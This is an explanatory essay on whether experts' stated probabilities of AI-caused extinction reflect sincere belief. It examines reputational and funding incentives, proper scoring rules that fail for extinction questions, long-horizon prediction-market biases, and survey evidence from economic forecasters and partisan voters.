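# Bets, markets and anonymous surveys as tests of sincere belief about AI extinction risk

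## Why a stated probability of AI catastrophe may differ from a belief

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters often state a probability, known as "p(doom)", that artificial intelligence will end humanity or wreck its future. Published values cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives figures between these: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and over 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of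 accuracy on short-run questions, tend to give much lower probabilities than AI specialists.

Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are for extinction, in which everyone or nearly everyone dies. Yampolskiy's is for existential catastrophe, which also includes futures where people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential. Other studies ask about catastrophe, often defined as the death of a tenth of the population. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could mean any of these. Differences in wording can probably change an estimate by a factor of several, but they seem unlikely to explain a range from effectively zero to 99%.

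Each camp also accuses the other of profiting from the probability it states. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He pointed to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses data and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports the charge and a reply from Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt describes as the largest of those donors. Open Philanthropy said that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Leahy and Gabe, who want work towards general AI to stop at once, make nearly the opposite accusation. They say that many people in AI safety put the chance of everyone dying above 10% and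 have not said so in public, which could be true of some people while Sacks's charge is true of others.

A person's *report* is the probability they state, and their *belief* is the probability they actually hold and would act on if nobody were watching. A *posture incentive* is any gain or loss of reputation, job, funding or influence that depends on what probability others know the person has stated. Sacks alleges that posture incentives push reports up, while Leahy and Gabe allege that reluctance keeps them down.

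### Pressures towards lower and higher numbers

Scientists who call a danger likely risk sounding like cranks, whereas calling it unlikely but worth attention sounds sober. This pattern predates AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10% chance and thought the conservative course was to play that down. His fellow physicist Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Two people could therefore agree on the odds and still give the public opposite impressions, because one was being careful about a scientific claim and the other about a decision.

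Fear of causing panic can also lead people to understate the risk. Someone who expects public alarm to produce hasty laws, or to convince rival governments that AI is worth racing to build, has a reason to give a low probability or decline to give one. That reason need not be selfish, and it can apply even when answers are anonymous.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes guests being cautious about voicing their fears of AI at a dinner with an elected official. Soares urged them to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official answered that a superintelligence could wipe humanity out and that the process might start within three years. Soares is an advocate with a book to promote, and admits that some people suspect officials of telling supporters what they want to hear.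 If this official was doing that, the guests were understating their concern while the official was overstating it.

It is harder to tell whether working for an AI company leads people to understate the risk or overstate it. Hinton, in One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), said that many people in big companies play the risks down in public, and that anyone who takes a company's money will end up censoring themselves. This fits the ordinary expectation that loyal staff will not call their employer's product lethal. Yet several critics think AI companies gain when their product is described that way. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that talk of extinction draws regulators away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us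 all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a technology described as able to end civilisation will also seem able to handle office tasks such as answering emails. Kayser-Bril infers the motive mostly from who benefited. Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not", so his claim is about their effect and leaves open whether the speakers believe them.

Hubinger published his estimate in September 2026, weeks before Anthropic's stock market flotation. Axios reports that it was widely read as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The estimate is more credible if he was speaking against his employer's interest, as the first reading implies, than if he was serving it, as the second does. An observer who cannot tell whether such an estimate helps or hurts Anthropic cannot correct for the pressure on Hubinger to state a higher or lower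 number.

Funding more clearly favours high estimates in one part of the field. An organisation that exists to reduce AI risk depends on donors who think the risk is large, so a staff member who came to think it negligible would be in an awkward position. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article on the AI debate in Washington, quotes a biosecurity and AI researcher who thought existential risk had taken over the policy debate on little evidence, and who spoke only anonymously "to avoid losing funding". Weiss-Blatt's billion dollars shows that such funding exists, but not that anyone changed their stated probability to get it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it is no argument against a risk that some rich people agree it exists.

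Concern for their standing among colleagues may also affect the probability people state. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay by an AI researcher with ten years in the field, attributes the profession's quiet about extinction to culture and history, including several rounds of hype that came to nothing. Giving a high number in such a community makes a person look naive, while a group that formed around the danger may take a low number as a sign that the person has not thought about it.

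Wanting to look accurate can move a person's forecast towards the consensus. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models a forecaster who sees public information, with average *μ*, and a private signal *s*. The honest forecast is the weighted average (*τs* + *νμ*)/(*τ* + *ν*), where *τ* and *ν* measure how precise the private and the public information are. Suppose the newspapers lead everyone to expect inflation of 2%, while an economist's own data, equally precise, point to 4%. The honest forecast is 3%. An audience that trusts it will infer that the private data pointed to 4%. But the economist expects inflation to be 3%, so those data will probably look a point off. The economist would seem better informed if the audience thought the private data pointed to 3%, and a forecast of 2.5% would create that impression.

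An audience that understands forecasters' incentives stops taking forecasts at face value, and a forecaster can then credibly convey only the direction of their private information, not its strength. A prize for the single best forecast encourages forecasters to exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, because a sole winner does not have to share the credit. Marinovic and colleagues find that when forecasters also have an incentive to stay close to the consensus, they report honestly only if the two incentives exactly cancel.

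The model concerns quantities like inflation, which the audience eventually sees, so it applies only loosely to extinction. Still, it suggests that people who want to seem well informed can shift their stated probability towards their audience's consensus, giving a lower number at a machine-learning conference and a higher one at a workshop on AI safety.

### Misreporting, motivated belief and selection

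A group's motive for giving a particular estimate does not prove that its members are lying. A suspiciously convenient estimate can arise in at least three ways, and people who trade accusations about p(doom) tend to confuse them.

*Misreporting* means saying what one does not believe, as when a researcher thinks the probability is 30% but says 5%. Someone can give two different figures without misreporting. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superhuman AI, quotes Hinton saying that if he were advising governments he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. It also quotes him saying in an April 2024 question session that he thinks the existential threat is "more than 50%". He might seem to be misreporting because the lower figure is for officials, but the two figures measure different things. Only the first has a 20-year limit, and extinction is narrower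 than an existential threat. He may also have given his own reading of the arguments on one occasion and a figure adjusted for colleagues who disagree on the other. People do hold both kinds of estimate and can sincerely report either.

*Motivated belief* means sincerely believing something because it is profitable or comforting. Bengio, whose work helped to found modern AI, describes this in himself. He read Stuart Russell's book on the dangers of uncontrolled AI before its publication in 2019 and followed the argument, but he went on feeling good about his research, "looking the other way" on catastrophe. He explains that people want to see their work as good for the world, and that it hurts to suspect otherwise. In an anonymous survey in 2019, he would presumably have given the same untroubled answer he gave everyone else. Motivated belief can also raise estimates of risk, since people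 who have staked their careers on preventing a disaster have some reason to find it likely. Bengio warns of self-serving bias on both sides and includes himself.

*Selection* can raise a group's average estimate without distorting anyone's beliefs. People who already think AI may kill everyone take jobs where they can work on the problem, and people who think the idea silly go elsewhere. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. Its recruiters also filter applicants. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that candidates face an interview question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. A high average probability of catastrophe among Anthropic's staff would therefore be expected even if every employee had formed a view before applying and reported it accurately.

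*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports a remark by Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, that more senior employees of AI developers are generally more concerned. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which of three explanations is right. Senior people may know more, or there may be a selection effect in which the most worried people joined first and rose. Senior people may also hold more shares, in which case a critic like Serazio would expect them to talk up the technology's power, while a believer in ordinary corporate loyalty would expect them to talk it down.

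Anonymity and money can at best expose misreporting, where people state a probability they don't believe. They can't expose motivated belief, because a motivated believer sincerely holds the number they state and would give it to any listener. Payment might lead such a person to think harder and change their mind, but they would then be reporting a new belief. Neither method corrects for selection, which requires asking different people. Misreporting and motivated belief are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A speaker facing a listener who would be put off by a high number may give a lower one without meaning to, and notice only afterwards.

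A sincere estimate can also be a poor one. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, can testify to what many people at the leading laboratories think, but rejects the idea that humanity might be gone in five years.

### Comparing answers with and without the incentive

Researchers can detect misreporting by comparing the answers that the same people, or similar people, give with and without an incentive to posture. If the answers change when the incentive is removed, some people were misreporting, and the direction of the change shows whether they were overstating or understating the probability. Marinovic and colleagues propose comparing economic forecasters' answers in surveys that publish names with those in surveys that do not.

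Constantin reports that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. He still warned publicly that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This is evidence that the shares didn't motivate his warning, but it is weaker than it seems because leaving brought another incentive. His resignation post passed 150 million views, and a large audience is also a reward. People who give up that much money are also unlikely to be representative of the staff.

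Hinton's departure from Google is harder to interpret. He calls the popular story, that he had to quit in order to tell the truth, a myth. He told One Decision that he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that his boss had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked. But he timed his exit so that he could speak about the risks at a particular meeting, and he thinks he would have censored himself had he stayed. His views on AI were also changing in the same period, so any difference between what he said before and after leaving could reflect a change of belief, a change of candour or both.

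A good comparison of anonymous and named answers puts the same question, about the same outcome by the same date, at about the same time, to people who differ only in whether anyone will know their answer. Those promised anonymity also have to believe the promise. Finding no difference is harder to interpret than finding one. It may mean that people were candid all along, that they did not trust the organiser, or that some overstated their probability and others understated it, and the average hid both. Even with anonymity, a respondent who wants the survey's headline figure to alarm or calm the public can misstate their belief as easily as in a signed answer.

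### Paying for an honest probability

Payment for accuracy leaves the old incentives in place and adds a new one meant to favor honesty, but some payment formulas reward overclaiming instead. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and is paid $100 times the probability they gave to the actual outcome. An honest report of 70% earns $70 if it rains and $30 if it stays dry, which averages $58 by the forecaster's own odds. A report of 100% earns $100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, which averages $70.

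A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting their true belief. One standard version pays $100 minus $100 times the square of the error, which is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70% earns $91 if it rains and $51 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of $79. Reporting 100% lowers the expected payment to $70, and reporting 90% or 50% lowers it to $75. If the belief is *p* and the report is *r*, misreporting reduces the expected payment by $100 × (*r* − *p*)², which is zero only when the two agree.

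Under a squared-error penalty, forecasters do best in expectation by reporting what they believe, but they lose little by shading the number slightly. Saying 60% when they believe 70% costs them one dollar in expectation, so they come out ahead if the lie improves their reputation by an amount they value at two dollars. A researcher who believes 30% and says 10% would lose $4 on the same scale, which is little compared with a job. The stakes have to be large compared with whatever the forecaster gains by misreporting, and the forecaster has to expect to collect. Someone forecasting rain can expect to collect because everyone knows by the next evening whether it rained.

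## Why a question about extinction cannot reward an honest answer

Someone who forecasts human extinction can collect a payment only if it does not happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to pay them or to spend the money. A payment that shrinks with the squared error of a forecast rewards people for stating their true probability of rain, but on extinction it rewards them for answering zero, whatever they believe.

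### The best report is zero

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction by some date is *p* and reports *q*. If people survive, the outcome counts as 0, so the error is *q* and the forecaster collects $100 × (1 − *q*²). If people die out, the forecaster collects nothing, whatever *q* was. The expected payment is therefore $100 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²). Changing *p* scales this payment but doesn't change which *q* maximizes it. The forecaster does best by reporting *q* = 0, whether they think extinction is nearly impossible or 90% likely.

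Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 30%. An honest report earns $91 if people survive, which is worth 0.7 × $91 = $63.70 at the forecaster's own odds. A report of zero earns $100 if people survive, which is worth $70, or $6.30 more than the honest report. In the rain example, honesty paid only because the forecaster also collected $51 when the less likely outcome occurred. Nobody can collect that payment after extinction.

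Some forecasting sites use a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens ordinarily scores minus infinity, but one who wrongly rules out extinction never receives that penalty. If a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is (1 − *p*)ln(1 − *q*), which is 0 at *q* = 0 and negative everywhere else. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports 30% has an expected score of about −0.25.

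A question about extinction cannot reward an honest answer because the chance of payment depends on what the forecaster is predicting. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the organiser will probably never check the answer, as long as the chance of payment is fixed, because a fixed chance shrinks every expected score in the same proportion.

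Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, use a more general result: a proper scoring rule stops being proper once one outcome carries more weight than another. Suppose that a dollar after the event is worth *w* times as much to the forecaster as a dollar without it. Under the squared-error rule, the best report is then *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*), which equals the forecaster's true belief *p* when *w* is 1. If *w* is 0.1, a forecaster who believes 30% should report about 4%. An organiser who knew *w* could calculate the 30% from the 4%. But if *w* is 0, the best report is 0 for any belief short of certainty, so the organiser could not recover the forecaster's belief.

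The temptation is much stronger for some forecasters than for others. Someone who believes the risk is 30% loses $6.30 by answering honestly, while someone who believes it is 1% loses only about a cent. So the rule mostly penalises the most worried forecasters, and gives those with very low estimates little reason to lower them further.

Some forecasters have noticed that a question about extinction cannot reward an honest answer. On Metaculus, a site where people compete for points, the forecast for jzima's 2017 question *Human extinction by 2100* stood at 1% in October 2025. The forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment that the best strategy on Metaculus's extinction question is to enter the lowest probability the site allows, because nobody will care about the points if humanity is gone. The post's author thinks some forecasters take such comments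 seriously. The 1% may still be close to what most forecasters on the site believe. Hoga and Lehmann cite evidence that people like to be honest and give up some reward for it, so probably few forecasters report zero.

Good Judgment Open announced that it would not score forecasts on its 2022 question *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* This removed the reward for saying zero, but it also removed any reward for working hard at the answer, and forecasters had as much incentive as before to use their answers to signal a position.

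### A contract that pays the dead

Bets run into the same obstacle. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 30% would normally value a "yes" contract that pays $1 if it happens at 30 cents. But the contract pays only if everyone is dead, so it is worth nothing to anyone who plans to hold it to the end. The matching "no" contract pays $1 in every future where someone is alive to collect. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the two biggest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, list no extinction question in large part because everyone could buy "no" and count on a profit.

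A trader might still buy "yes" in the hope of selling it next year to someone more frightened. That buyer would also have to hope to resell it, and the last owner would have no one to sell to. A price based on resale reflects traders' guesses about each other's moods, so it could change a lot without anyone's belief about extinction changing.

Decision theorists discussed a version of this problem half a century ago. The usual way to infer someone's beliefs from their choices, formalized by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to see which events they will bet on. Aumann objected to this in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops the objection into several cases. In one example, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the odds are even, but if she died, nothing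 would matter to him, including money. He will therefore bet every dollar on her survival, and someone using Savage's method would conclude that he gives her no chance of dying.

In a milder version of the case, Mr. Smith would go on with his life after her death but enjoy everything half as much. His bets would then imply a one-in-three chance that she dies, although he believes the chance is one in two. His choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions in both versions, so an observer could not tell from them that the inferred belief is wrong. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to draw on preferences that go beyond choices, such as what a person says they would prefer in a hypothetical situation. For extinction, that means relying again on the kind of unpaid statement that betting was supposed to improve on.

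### Locking up money until 2100

A contract on extinction by 2100 would be hard to trade even if people could collect their winnings after extinction, because 2100 is 74 years away. In a fully collateralised market, the buyer and seller together deposit the dollar that the winner will receive, and the market holds it until the question settles. If "yes" costs 30 cents, the buyer deposits 30 cents and the seller deposits 70.

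In a market that pays no interest, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can sell "yes" at a price *s* by depositing 1 − *s* now, and will receive $1 in 2100. If invested at 4% a year instead, the deposit would grow by a factor of 1.04⁷⁴, or about 18.2. Selling is better only if 18.2 × (1 − *s*) is less than 1, which requires a price above about 94.5 cents. At 50 cents the seller would double their money over 74 years, a return of less than 1% a year. The price could therefore stay at 50 cents even if every trader thought extinction impossible, because selling would earn them less than investing the money at 4%.

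In 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Three days later, "yes" was trading at 3%. The post *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* calculates that a skeptic could win about $13,000 by betting the price down to 1%, but would have to lock up more than $1 million until the end of December. That is a return of about 1%, and traders had better uses for the money. They had wagered about $3.3 million by the end of the year, and "no" returned 5.5% on an annual basis (Bloomberg Law, *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket*, 2026). Almost no trader expected the event, yet its 3% price is higher than the Metaculus figure for human extinction.

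The same post describes prices moving for reasons unrelated to belief. In late October 2024, contracts on Kamala Harris winning safely Republican states such as Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. On election day they rose to about 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against Harris there were selling their positions to free cash for other bets.

Larger datasets show the same tendency. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) finds that prices are fairly accurate close to settlement, but that contracts on unlikely events are overpriced, and those on likely events underpriced, when settlement is far off. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) studies Polymarket contracts that traders treated as nearly settled. These traded further below a dollar the longer the wait, and correcting for the cost of waiting removed 48% to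 88% of that pattern. Gebele and Matthes therefore describe market prices as discounted probabilities.

The size of the effect is disputed. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, ran simulated markets in which language models traded on an event whose true probability Maresca knew. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found in real markets. This is weak reassurance about a contract on 2100, because the delay may affect language models less than it affects people, and two years is far shorter than the 74 years until 2100. Paying interest on traders' positions removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Kalshi has paid such interest since October 2024 and Polymarket, on selected long-dated markets, since September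 2025. Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, proposes going further by having the operator invest the deposits in a diversified portfolio.

Paying interest on deposits works well for most distant questions, but a question about extinction has two faults, and interest fixes only the delay. The other fault is that the payout on "yes" is worthless after extinction, so nobody who plans to hold "yes" to the end will pay anything for it. The delay raises the price instead, because nobody will sell "yes" below about 94.5 cents when they could invest the deposit elsewhere. This minimum doesn't depend on the seller's belief about the risk, since the other investment would be just as useless after extinction as the deposit. If everyone traded only for money and held to the end, buyers would offer nothing, sellers would ask for 94.5 cents, and no trade would take place. Paying 4% interest would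 lower the sellers' price to zero, where it would match the buyers' offer but still wouldn't reflect anyone's estimate of the risk.

Any price must come from people who trade for other reasons, such as amusement, making a point or reselling. *The curve of AI death* says that AI-extinction markets on Manifold, which uses play money, behave more like opinion polls.

### Where extinction fits among questions nobody can check

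Lehmann reviews more than 25 payment schemes for questions whose answers the organiser cannot check at the time, and sorts the questions by who can learn the truth and when. A participant in a drug trial may be the only person who will ever know whether they drank alcohol during it. An eyewitness saw a crime that the police can no longer observe. A forecast of next quarter's sales is easier to reward, because the firm will see the sales and can pay based on them. For the remaining class of questions, the reward is meaningless by the time the truth is known.

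Lehmann gives the example of a manager who wants to know how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. An employee who will be paid for an accurate report after the quarter ends has a strong incentive to report zero whatever the true risk, because a bankrupt firm will pay nothing and accuracy is rewarded only if the firm survives. Lehmann puts global catastrophes in the same class, since the prospect of a reward after one will not motivate experts much.

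The manager can deposit the employee's fee with a bank, which will still be there to pay it if the firm goes bankrupt. This wouldn't work for human extinction, because no bank would survive it.

Lehmann puts forecasts that resolve after the people involved have died in a different class, with the drug trial, because in practice nobody concerned will see the answer. A question about extinction by 2100 therefore belongs to both classes, and a method that deals with the long wait may not fix the worthless reward. Asking about extinction by the end of next year removes most of the delay, but forecasters still do best by reporting a probability of zero.

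### Outcomes that leave someone to pay

Asking about a disaster that people would survive can restore some reward for honesty. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. Much of the gap between that and their 1% for extinction must reflect a real difference in likelihood, since killing everyone is far harder than killing a tenth of the population. Some of the gap could also arise because forecasters can still enjoy their points after the smaller disaster.

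A survivor might not be able to collect any winnings, because courts, banks and the currency might all have failed. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* argues that markets would probably collapse after such an event but might not, and that some routes to extinction, such as a nuclear winter, would be slow enough to leave time for settling bets. A commenter on *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, who lives in Australia, hesitates to bet on nuclear war because the winnings come in US dollars and the Australian government seems the most likely to keep working. Each forecaster has a private value of *w* in the earlier formula. It could be close to zero for someone who expects money to be useless and above 1 for someone who expects to need it badly, so the organiser can't tell how far to correct a report, or in which direction.

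The possibility of extinction also distorts answers to these milder questions. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates this with a die. A contract pays $1 on a roll of 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels all bets. It should sell for 60 cents instead of 50, because three of the five rolls that count are winners. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a catastrophe with survivors, a 10% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of neither. The honest answer is 30% if the question counts extinction as a catastrophe and 20% if it doesn't, but in both cases the answer with the highest expected reward is 20/90, or about 22%. Over a single year the distortion is usually tiny. By the post's estimate, it would raise the fair price of a contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025 from 9 cents to 9.27.

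Impatience creates a larger distortion, which pushes reports up. If a site settles a question as soon as the disaster strikes, people who predicted the disaster are paid then, while people who predicted no disaster must wait until the deadline. Suppose any disaster would come 20 years from now, the deadline is 2100 and the forecaster discounts future money at 4% a year. A payment after 20 years is worth about 8.3 times as much as a payment after 74 years, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 48%.

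Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in the records of 202 Metaculus forecasters. When events with a 30% chance could be settled only on a fixed date, the average forecast was about 33%. When they could happen and be scored at any time before the deadline, it was about 36%. The difference fits the theory, but impatience may not be the whole cause. The formula implies that forecasters valued early points about 17% more than late ones, which is a lot when the median forecast horizon was about four months. People may instead overestimate how soon things will happen. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts err in the other direction when the question is whether something will *not* happen, which a simple bias like that would not explain.

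Their preferred remedy is to settle everything on a fixed date. If that date is 2100, honesty is rewarded again, but the reward is negligible. At 4% a year, $100 paid in 2100 is worth about $5.50 today. Saying 10% while believing 30% costs $4 when payment is prompt, but would cost only 22 cents in today's money if payment came in 2100. *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column, adds that whoever wins a bet 100 years from now won't be alive to enjoy the money.

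If AI systems took control but left people alive, the winner of a bet could still collect, provided that whoever ran the economy honoured old contracts. But it would be hard to agree that this had happened. People who hand more and more decisions to machines could disagree for decades about whether they had lost control or delegated it, and a bet needs a date and a judge. Even simple questions can be hard to settle. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody objects, and a disputed case can go to a vote. One commenter on the post about Christ's return reports that a market on a Ukrainian minerals deal settled as "yes" although no deal had taken place. If traders can't agree on whether governments have signed a deal, they are unlikely to agree on whether humanity has permanently lost its potential.

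### Three ways to pay anyway

An organiser who wants an answer about extinction itself has to change the timing of the payment. For example, the skeptic can give the pessimist money now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world is still here.

Another approach is to pay forecasters for predicting other people's answers, which researchers can check as soon as they collect them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose that teams of accurate forecasters predict each other's median estimate, so that the teams learn within days how well they did on a question about 2040. Karger et al. acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

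Karger and colleagues also propose paying forecasters for accuracy on a different question that will be settled within a few years and whose answer should bear on the larger risk. This gives forecasters a financial reason to answer the near-term question honestly, but someone still has to judge how relevant its answer is to extinction risk, and no payment depends on whether that judgement is sincere.

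## What anonymity and payment do to answers in other fields

Economists and political scientists have studied how anonymity and payment for accuracy affect survey answers. They mostly ask about quantities such as growth and unemployment, which eventually appear in official statistics, so they can compare answers with the truth as well as with one another.

### Economists with and without their names

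The best-known anonymous survey of American forecasters is the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which publishes each forecast under a code number instead of a name. Marinovic and colleagues quote the economist Dean Croushore, who explained in 1993 that with anonymity, forecasters who expect 5% growth can say so without pressure to conform. Croushore added that some economists expect forecasts to be less accurate when forecasters face few consequences for bad ones.

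Croushore was worried about herding, but forecasters who compete for attention may instead exaggerate how much they differ from the consensus. Anonymity should spread forecasts out if named forecasters herd, but if they exaggerate, it should have the opposite effect. To see which incentive was stronger, Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of US growth from surveys that the magazine *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimate that an honest forecaster would have given private information a weight of about 13%, leaving 87% for what everyone already expected. The forecasters gave it about 27%. That looks like exaggeration, although forecasters who sincerely overrate their own information would produce the same pattern.

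But Marinovic and colleagues found that the anonymous forecasts in the Philadelphia survey differed from one another more than those in a survey that names its forecasters. They suggest that anonymous forecasters may exaggerate even more than named ones, but say this needs closer study. The two panels may also differ in how good their information is.

Industry experts say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the number they have already prepared for public release. According to Marinovic and colleagues, they do this because changing the number is extra work and because a forecaster who sent a different one might worry that the survey's editor would notice.

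The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a similar anonymous survey, and in 2013 it asked the panelists how they fill it in. *Results of the second special SPF questionnaire* (ECB, 2014) reports 45 replies. Most of these panelists send their latest available forecast, and 86% publish at least part of what they send. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) puts the share who reuse an existing forecast at more than 80% in 2013 and more than 90% in 2008. Gemmi and Valchev's evidence for the United States is less direct. They cite the same industry experts and note that the anonymous Philadelphia survey and the Blue Chip survey, which publishes names, contain essentially the same patterns of error.

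Gemmi and Valchev also tested whether the anonymous American forecasts are honest. An honest forecaster would take full account of the average forecast published last quarter, because it is useful public information. The gap between that average and the forecaster's own earlier forecast should therefore not help predict the error in their new one. But among forecasters who revised their forecasts of real growth by the same amount, each point by which the average had exceeded their earlier forecast was associated with growth about 0.57 points higher than the new forecast. The forecasters had moved too little towards the consensus, and the same was true for all 15 variables in the study. For most variables, they had also reacted too strongly to their other information. Gemmi and Valchev conclude that forecasters want to stand out, and that this incentive affects the anonymous survey because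 forecasters send it the same numbers they publish.

The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts mostly lack both errors. The staff write them for internal use, and the Fed releases them only after five years, so the staff have little to gain from standing out. This supports the view that incentives cause the errors, rather than a general human tendency to overreact. But the two groups are different people, and central bank economists who pool their information may simply be less overconfident than forecasters who each sell their own model.

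If the incentive explanation is right, surveys exaggerate how much forecasters disagree. In Gemmi and Valchev's model, honest beliefs about real growth would be less than half as dispersed as the published forecasts. But the average of the honest forecasts would also be less accurate, with a mean squared error 47% larger than that of the published average. Forecasters who exaggerate give extra weight to their private information, and errors in that information largely cancel when many forecasts are averaged, whereas errors in public information remain because everyone shares them.

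Seniority seems to matter as well. Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995) that forecasters make more radical and less accurate forecasts as they become older and more established, and took this as a sign that they are managing their reputations. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that older forecasters know how good they are and make bold forecasts to show it, while younger ones are less sure of their ability and stay near the consensus. Mitchell and Pearce found evidence in the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel that independent forecasters make more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. This is also consistent with reputation management if independents have more to gain from being noticed.

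Lamont used the *Business Week* survey. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on the anonymous Philadelphia survey and got results that contradict Lamont's. Stark argues that a difference in method between the surveys can explain both sets of results. The evidence that forecasters send the same number to every survey makes it hard to conclude that anonymity removed the incentive to be bold.

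Anonymity would not correct forecasts that are biased but sincere. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) matched forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal* survey to their political affiliations. Lakdawala says the data cover nearly 40 years and more than 300 economists, and the match was possible because the newspaper publishes names. When a Republican is president, Republican forecasters predict growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters do, and their forecasts are less accurate as a result.

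Kay and colleagues think these forecasters are sincere. The gap appears for growth but not for inflation, unemployment or interest rates, which they explain by the poorer quality of growth data, since it leaves more room for a forecaster's prior opinions. Republican forecasters also become more optimistic when tax cuts are in the news, as people would if they believed that tax cuts help growth. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because growth is also the figure a loyal partisan would most want to talk up. Without anonymous forecasts from the same people, it is hard to rule out that they are talking up growth out of loyalty.

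### Paying partisans for correct answers

American voters disagree about economic facts as well as forecasts. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) cites a 1988 survey that asked whether unemployment had improved since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. Over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may not have known, or may not have wanted to give Reagan credit.

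Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tried to separate these explanations by rewarding correct answers. In October 2008 they asked 626 people twelve factual questions in an online survey, with 20 seconds to answer each question, and analysed the answers of the 419 who identified with a party. For a random half of the sample, every correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. They scored answers from 0, the most Republican, to 1, the most Democratic. On the eight questions that clearly divided the parties, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 0.118 without the prize and 0.053 with it, a fall of 55%.

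A correct answer was worth an estimated 17 cents to a respondent, so more than half of the partisan gap may have come from people who valued cheering for their party at less than that. The organisers had also told everyone, with or without the prize, that they would not share the scores. Payment therefore removed a part of the gap that this promise had not. Some people seem to enjoy giving a loyal answer even when nobody they know will see it, and an anonymous survey leaves them free to do so.

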